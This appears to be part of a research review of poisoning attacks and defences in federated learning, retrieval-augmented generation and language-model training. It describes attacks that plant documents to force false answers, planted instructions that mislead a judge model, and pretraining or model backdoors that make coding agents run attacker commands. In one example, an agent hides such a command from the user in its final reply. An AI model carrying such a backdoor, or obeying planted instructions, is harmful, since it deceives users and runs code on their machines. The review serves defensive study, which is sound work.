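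The difference could matter in practice. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, 20 of the 150 updates are bad by the theorem's count, or 13%. If the server happens to copy a malicious update, the 50 copies raise the total to 70, or 47%. If all 70 contained values that were too low, trimming the 20 lowest would leave 50 of them in the average.

One of the paper's tests suggests that the server sometimes picks a malicious update. When the server used only the update it had selected, without the trimmed mean or the median, the error rate reached 0.91 under the Krum attack and under a backdoor attack. The full method kept the error rate between 0.05 and 0.07 in both cases, so the trimmed mean or median evidently corrected for the server's bad choices, at least against those attacks.

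An attacker could also try to make the server copy a malicious update. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every client's update, but not the copies the server adds, because the server is secure. Yet the server chooses those copies by applying a fixed formula to the clients' updates, so such an attacker could work out which update it would copy.

The paper tests 12 attacks, including two that it calls adaptive. Both come from a 2019 paper, so neither was designed to target FoundationFL. The paper cites PoisonedFL as evidence that other defences are vulnerable but does not include it among the 12. It includes an earlier fake-client attack, MPAF, which left FoundationFL's error rate at 0.05 or 0.06. That is limited reassurance, since MPAF also failed against FLTrust, which PoisonedFL later broke.

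### An independent comparison

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks they test it on. In *SoK* (systematisation of knowledge), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under the same conditions. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the data divided evenly or unevenly among clients. Clients sent an update after every training step in half the tests and after several steps in the other half.

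Averaged over all the defences, the 2020 attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 50.5%. Malicious clients that sent random numbers cut it to 50.3%. The average makes the 2020 attack look less useful than it is, because random noise does well against defences that look for outliers without using robust statistics. When the data were uneven and clients sent an update after every step, as in the 2020 experiments, the attack cut accuracy from 63.0% to 29.1%, while noise cut it to 42.8%. Noise did more damage when clients trained for several steps. Zhang and colleagues describe only the version of the attack designed for Krum. If they used it against every defence, the results understate what an attacker who knew the server's rule could do.

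The next table gives the average accuracy of some of the defences under the model-poisoning attacks.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% |

FLTrust had the highest accuracy on both datasets. It also resisted backdoors best on MNIST, where attackers succeeded on an average of 18.8% of their chosen inputs, compared with 76.7% under plain averaging. DnC, which finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes those farthest along it, came second in accuracy. Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging on MNIST. Bucketing, which averages updates in small groups to handle uneven data, did worst of all, but Zhang and colleagues combined it with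 Krum, and another rule might have given a better result.

FLTrust was the only defence to average about 80% accuracy with uneven data, but the benchmark gave it an advantage by supplying clean data that matched the clients' data, which a real server might struggle to obtain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that for uneven data there are "almost no robust defense methods available". Their benchmark includes neither PoisonedFL nor FoundationFL, so it cannot show which would prevail.

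### XFED and the disagreement over clean data

Attacks continued to develop in 2026. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) introduces an attack in which the malicious clients never communicate. Most earlier attacks require them to exchange information every round so they can send matching updates, and a firewall might notice the traffic. PoisonedFL avoids this by using fake clients that one attacker controls, but those must pass any checks the server makes on who is taking part.

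In XFED, the malware on each infected phone works alone. It computes an honest update from the phone's own data, then adds a change in a direction fixed beforehand. It sets the size of this change using only the sequence of models the server has sent. The updates have to be large enough to affect the model but small enough to pass as honest. The phones still work towards a common goal because the malware's author gave them all the same instructions in advance.

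Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets. They report that it got past eight defences, five of them robust aggregation rules, and did more damage than six earlier attacks. They concede that a trusted dataset on the server can help against such attacks, but reject this because federated learning is supposed to keep client data off the server.

That objection does not apply to FLTrust as originally described, since the server's examples can come from employees or paid workers instead of clients. Making sure those examples are representative is harder, because the server cannot see the clients' data. Clean data is also not enough by itself. FLTrust had a clean dataset when PoisonedFL raised its error rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.35 to 0.89.

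These results are clearer evidence of progress against known attacks than of the field converging on a secure method. FLTrust's designers tested it against existing attacks and against one they built specifically to defeat it, but it still failed against PoisonedFL, which two of them later helped create. Their tailored attack, like the 2020 attack, tried to do as much harm as possible within each round. PoisonedFL succeeded by spreading the harm over many rounds.

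## What does the work mean for deployed models and for training data?

Fang and colleagues gave their attacker control of 20 of 100 clients, and later tests of attacks and defences mostly assume a similar share. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) object in *Back to the Drawing Board* that no attacker could realistically control that share of a large phone system. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The paper puts Gboard's installations at about a billion, so an attacker with 25% of the clients, as some leading attacks assume, would need 250 million phones.

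### What an attack on phones would cost

An attacker must break into a real phone's software to send crafted updates from it. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, pay for access to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one by compromising a popular app. The malicious software would then have to evade Android's abuse checks, and engineers would have to keep it working as the keyboard app changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that people with those skills could make money more directly by stealing login details. An insider at the app's maker might reach a large share of the phones, but could probably take over the server too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

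They therefore set the practical limit at 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which doesn't require breaking into devices. For Gboard, those limits are 100,000 phones and one million phones, respectively. They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round, and tested both existing attacks and stronger ones they designed. The table gives the model's accuracy when the server simply averaged the clients' updates.

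| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging "highly robust" on this evidence, but the losses in the last column are hard to reconcile with that description. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a production system, and two of these losses are larger. Even a tiny share of malicious phones would also take part in many training rounds in a real system. Google's Japanese keyboard model used 6,500 phones per round, so if 0.01% of phones were malicious, nearly half the rounds would include at least one. Plain averaging puts no limit on how much that phone could change the result.

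Their case for simple defences is stronger. Under *norm bounding*, the server shrinks any update longer than a set length and then averages as usual. This protected the models about as well as the more elaborate rules. Even with 1% of clients malicious, a hundred times the supposed limit for model poisoning, attacks on robust rules reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Capping the amount of data each client may contribute was similarly effective against data poisoning.

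The paper also bears on how much the 2020 results matter in practice. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the federated systems then in use all relied on plain averaging. Krum, the rule that the 2020 attack damaged most, was already a poor candidate for deployment. Without any attack, with 1,000 clients and uneven data, it reached 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the plain average and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6%.

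### Fake phones

Xie and colleagues accept that an attacker could not afford to take over a large share of real phones. Their attack, PoisonedFL, uses fake phones instead, which they say an attacker could run on a laptop with Android emulators (programs that imitate a phone). They say the attack breaks several defences, including norm bounding.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep fake clients out. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the company should improve its identity checks before deploying federated learning. The disagreement is mostly about who can register a client. An attacker can easily control a large share of the clients if the server accepts anyone who has the app. But if each device must prove that it is a genuine phone running unmodified software, an emulator should fail the check, and the attacker would have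 to buy or hijack phones instead.

The cost of an attack therefore depends heavily on the size of the system. With 5 fake clients for every 100 genuine ones, PoisonedFL still defeated most of the defences on CIFAR-10. The Japanese keyboard model drew on 35.5 million phones, so the same ratio would take almost 1.8 million fake phones, or about $44 million at $25 each. An app with 10,000 users would take 500 fake phones, costing $12,500. Identity checks that make an attack on Gboard extremely expensive may therefore not protect a small company.

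In Google's newer system, phones upload data instead of model updates, so an attacker can still supply bad data but can't craft the updates. In the simulations, bad data did much less damage than crafted updates.

### Institutions and volunteers

When hospitals or banks train a model together, the shares of malicious members in the 2020 paper are realistic, since one out of five is 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider the risk small. In their tests, data poisoning had no effect in this setting, even with a plain average. They did not test model poisoning there, but argue that it is unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. A contract may deter a bank from cheating, but it doesn't stop an outsider who breaks into an honest bank's servers, so protection against that depends on the bank's own security.

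Their analysis does not cover volunteers who train a language model together over the open internet. Such a project could lack the huge number of participants that dilutes an attacker's influence when phones train a model, and it could also lack the contracts that bind institutions. If anyone could join under several names, the 2020 paper's assumptions would fit the project better than they fit Gboard.

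### Would anyone notice the damage?

According to NIST, routine monitoring usually reveals an untargeted attack, but Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that small losses in accuracy can go unnoticed. A company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack, so it may assume that 80% is the best it can get.

The size of the loss explains most of this difference. No company would knowingly release a model that guesses at random, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to settle for less damage. A competitor might be content with a loss of a few points. NIST adds that discovering the problem only at testing or deployment may be undesirable, so many defences work earlier, by cleaning the training data or changing the training method. It also recommends security measures that record where cleaned data came from and show whether anyone has altered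 them since.

### Planted documents

In Fang's work on retrieval-augmented generation, the attacker plants text instead of sending updates. These systems use a program called a retriever to find the few documents closest to a user's question and pass them to the language model. Many of the document collections draw on sources that strangers can edit, such as Wikipedia. An attacker can add text that matches a particular question and supports a false answer. For example, when someone asks who runs OpenAI, the system might name Tim Cook.

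An attacker can control a model's responses to targeted questions by planting very few texts. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, which Fang co-authored, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) planted five texts per question in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Without a defence, the nine attacks in their main tests produced the attacker's chosen response to 69–100% of the targeted questions.

Earlier that year, Fang and several of the same researchers had proposed RAGForensics, a system for finding planted texts after an attack (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). When a user reports a wrong answer, the system retrieves the five texts closest to the question and has a language model judge whether each one pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the texts that do and retrieves again, stopping once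 it has five that don't. If the provider then asks the question again and gets the same wrong answer, the cause was probably the language model's own mistake and not an attack.

In tests with three attacks on three datasets, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of texts correctly. Its accuracy was still at least 96.4% when the attacker knew how it worked and added the correct answer to the planted texts to disguise them.

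RAGForensics did much worse against four newer attacks that make the system refuse to answer. The planted texts contain instructions that misled the language model that was supposed to judge the texts. Under one of these attacks, Phantom, RAGForensics missed 79% of the planted texts on one dataset and 87% on another.

*Who Taught the Lie?* proposes a replacement, RAGOrigin, which measures the effect of each text instead of relying on a language model's verdict:

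1. The system ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and tries them five at a time, checking whether each batch reproduces the wrong answer. It stops when half the batches do not. If the planted texts fill the first five places, the first batch reproduces the error and the second does not, so the search ends after ten texts.
2. It gives each of these texts three scores: how close the retriever places it to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question after reading it, and how probable the text makes the wrong answer.
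3. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and divides the texts into two groups. It treats the higher-scoring group as planted.

The next table shows how often five of the attacks succeeded on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, before and after each system removed the texts it had flagged.

| Attack | No defence | After RAGForensics | After RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|
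| PoisonedRAG (black-box version) | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 85% | 68% | 0% |
| BadRAG | 97% | 78% | 0% |
| Phantom | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 93% | 93% | 0% |

Across the five main datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts it examined and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones. Each search took about two seconds and cost no more than $0.0004. But the last step always sorts the texts into two groups, so it would flag some even if nobody had planted any, and the provider needs a separate check that an attack took place. RAGOrigin and RAGForensics also both depend on users who notice wrong answers and report them honestly, and RAGForensics cannot trace attacks that cause random errors instead of an error the attacker chose.

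Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to clients in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. Their method, FLForensics, starts from an input that a deployed model has misclassified and looks for the clients that caused the error. They intend it for cases where the defences used during training have failed. They found such failures more likely when clients' data are very uneven or many clients are malicious.

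### Poisoned training text

Companies generally train large language models on machines they control, so no outsider sends updates, but much of the training text comes from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that text an attacker would need to write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

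The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The 2020 attack became effective only when more than about 10–15% of clients were malicious.

The difference in goals probably explains much of that gap. An untargeted attacker has to undo what the model learns from honest clients in every round. A backdoor adds a response to a phrase that almost never occurs in clean text, so little of the clean data contradicts it. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switched the model's language, and found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

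A backdoor can still survive the later training that turns a language model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the web text used to train three models, then used only clean data for the later stages. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared in a request. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a different kind of trigger, even the largest model did so for only 10.5%.

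Hu and colleagues' main attack used about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of poisoned text, some 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained, so these results do not show that 250 documents could take over an agent. When the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the earlier study, the largest model still ran the command occasionally. An attacker who wants reliable control may therefore need far more text than one who only wants gibberish.

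### Poisoned models

An attacker can also publish a finished model for others to download. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built backdoored models for coding agents that carried out the attacker's action in up to 96.2% of tests. Some outperformed the clean originals on standard benchmarks, which would give users a reason to choose them. Three of the researchers also contributed to a Microsoft report, *Trained to betray*, in which Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both let an attacker run code on a user's computer. Adapting a downloaded model to a new task does not reliably remove backdoors, according to the survey *Agents of Chaos* (2026).

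Syros and colleagues write that there is no established way to certify that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. Microsoft has developed a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor. The Hacker News (2026) reports that poisoned models tend to reproduce pieces of their poisoned training data, including the trigger, and show an unusual internal pattern when the trigger appears. They may also respond to approximate versions of the trigger. The scanner uses the leaked text to reconstruct possible triggers. AI News (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers tested the scanner on 47 models poisoned to do things such as print a fixed phrase or insert security flaws into code. Microsoft announced the scanner months before the two attacks on agents appeared, so those tests don't show that it would detect them.

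### What carries over to AI safety

The federated attacks and the attacks on language models both get past checks that test whether a contribution looks normal. In the 2020 attack on the trimmed mean, the malicious values lie close to the honest ones. A planted document is relevant to the question being asked, and a backdoored model passes its benchmarks. This is a good reason for anyone who builds a model from other people's contributions to control who can contribute and record where each contribution came from.

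The defences transfer less well. The two tests in the 2020 paper reject updates that make the model worse on clean examples. Such tests would not have detected the poisoning in Hu and colleagues' models, which scored within one point of clean models on general benchmarks and ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts when no trigger was present. A company could in principle treat each training document as a client and take the median of the documents' effects on the model, but documents differ far more than the clients in these experiments do, and a median would probably discard facts that only a few documents contain.

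Most of Fang's federated attacks also aim at a different kind of harm from the one that worries AI safety researchers. They reduce the overall accuracy of small image classifiers, whereas safety researchers worry that a large model will behave well until a particular situation arises. The work on planted documents is closer to this concern because those attacks target particular questions. However, the provider can remove the false answer by deleting the planted text, while a backdoor in a model's parameters remains after the document that caused it is deleted.

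Tracing also needs a visible error to start from. In an example from Syros and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to find unfinished tasks in a project. The agent runs the attacker's command alongside the search but mentions only the search results in its final reply, so the user sees no error to report.
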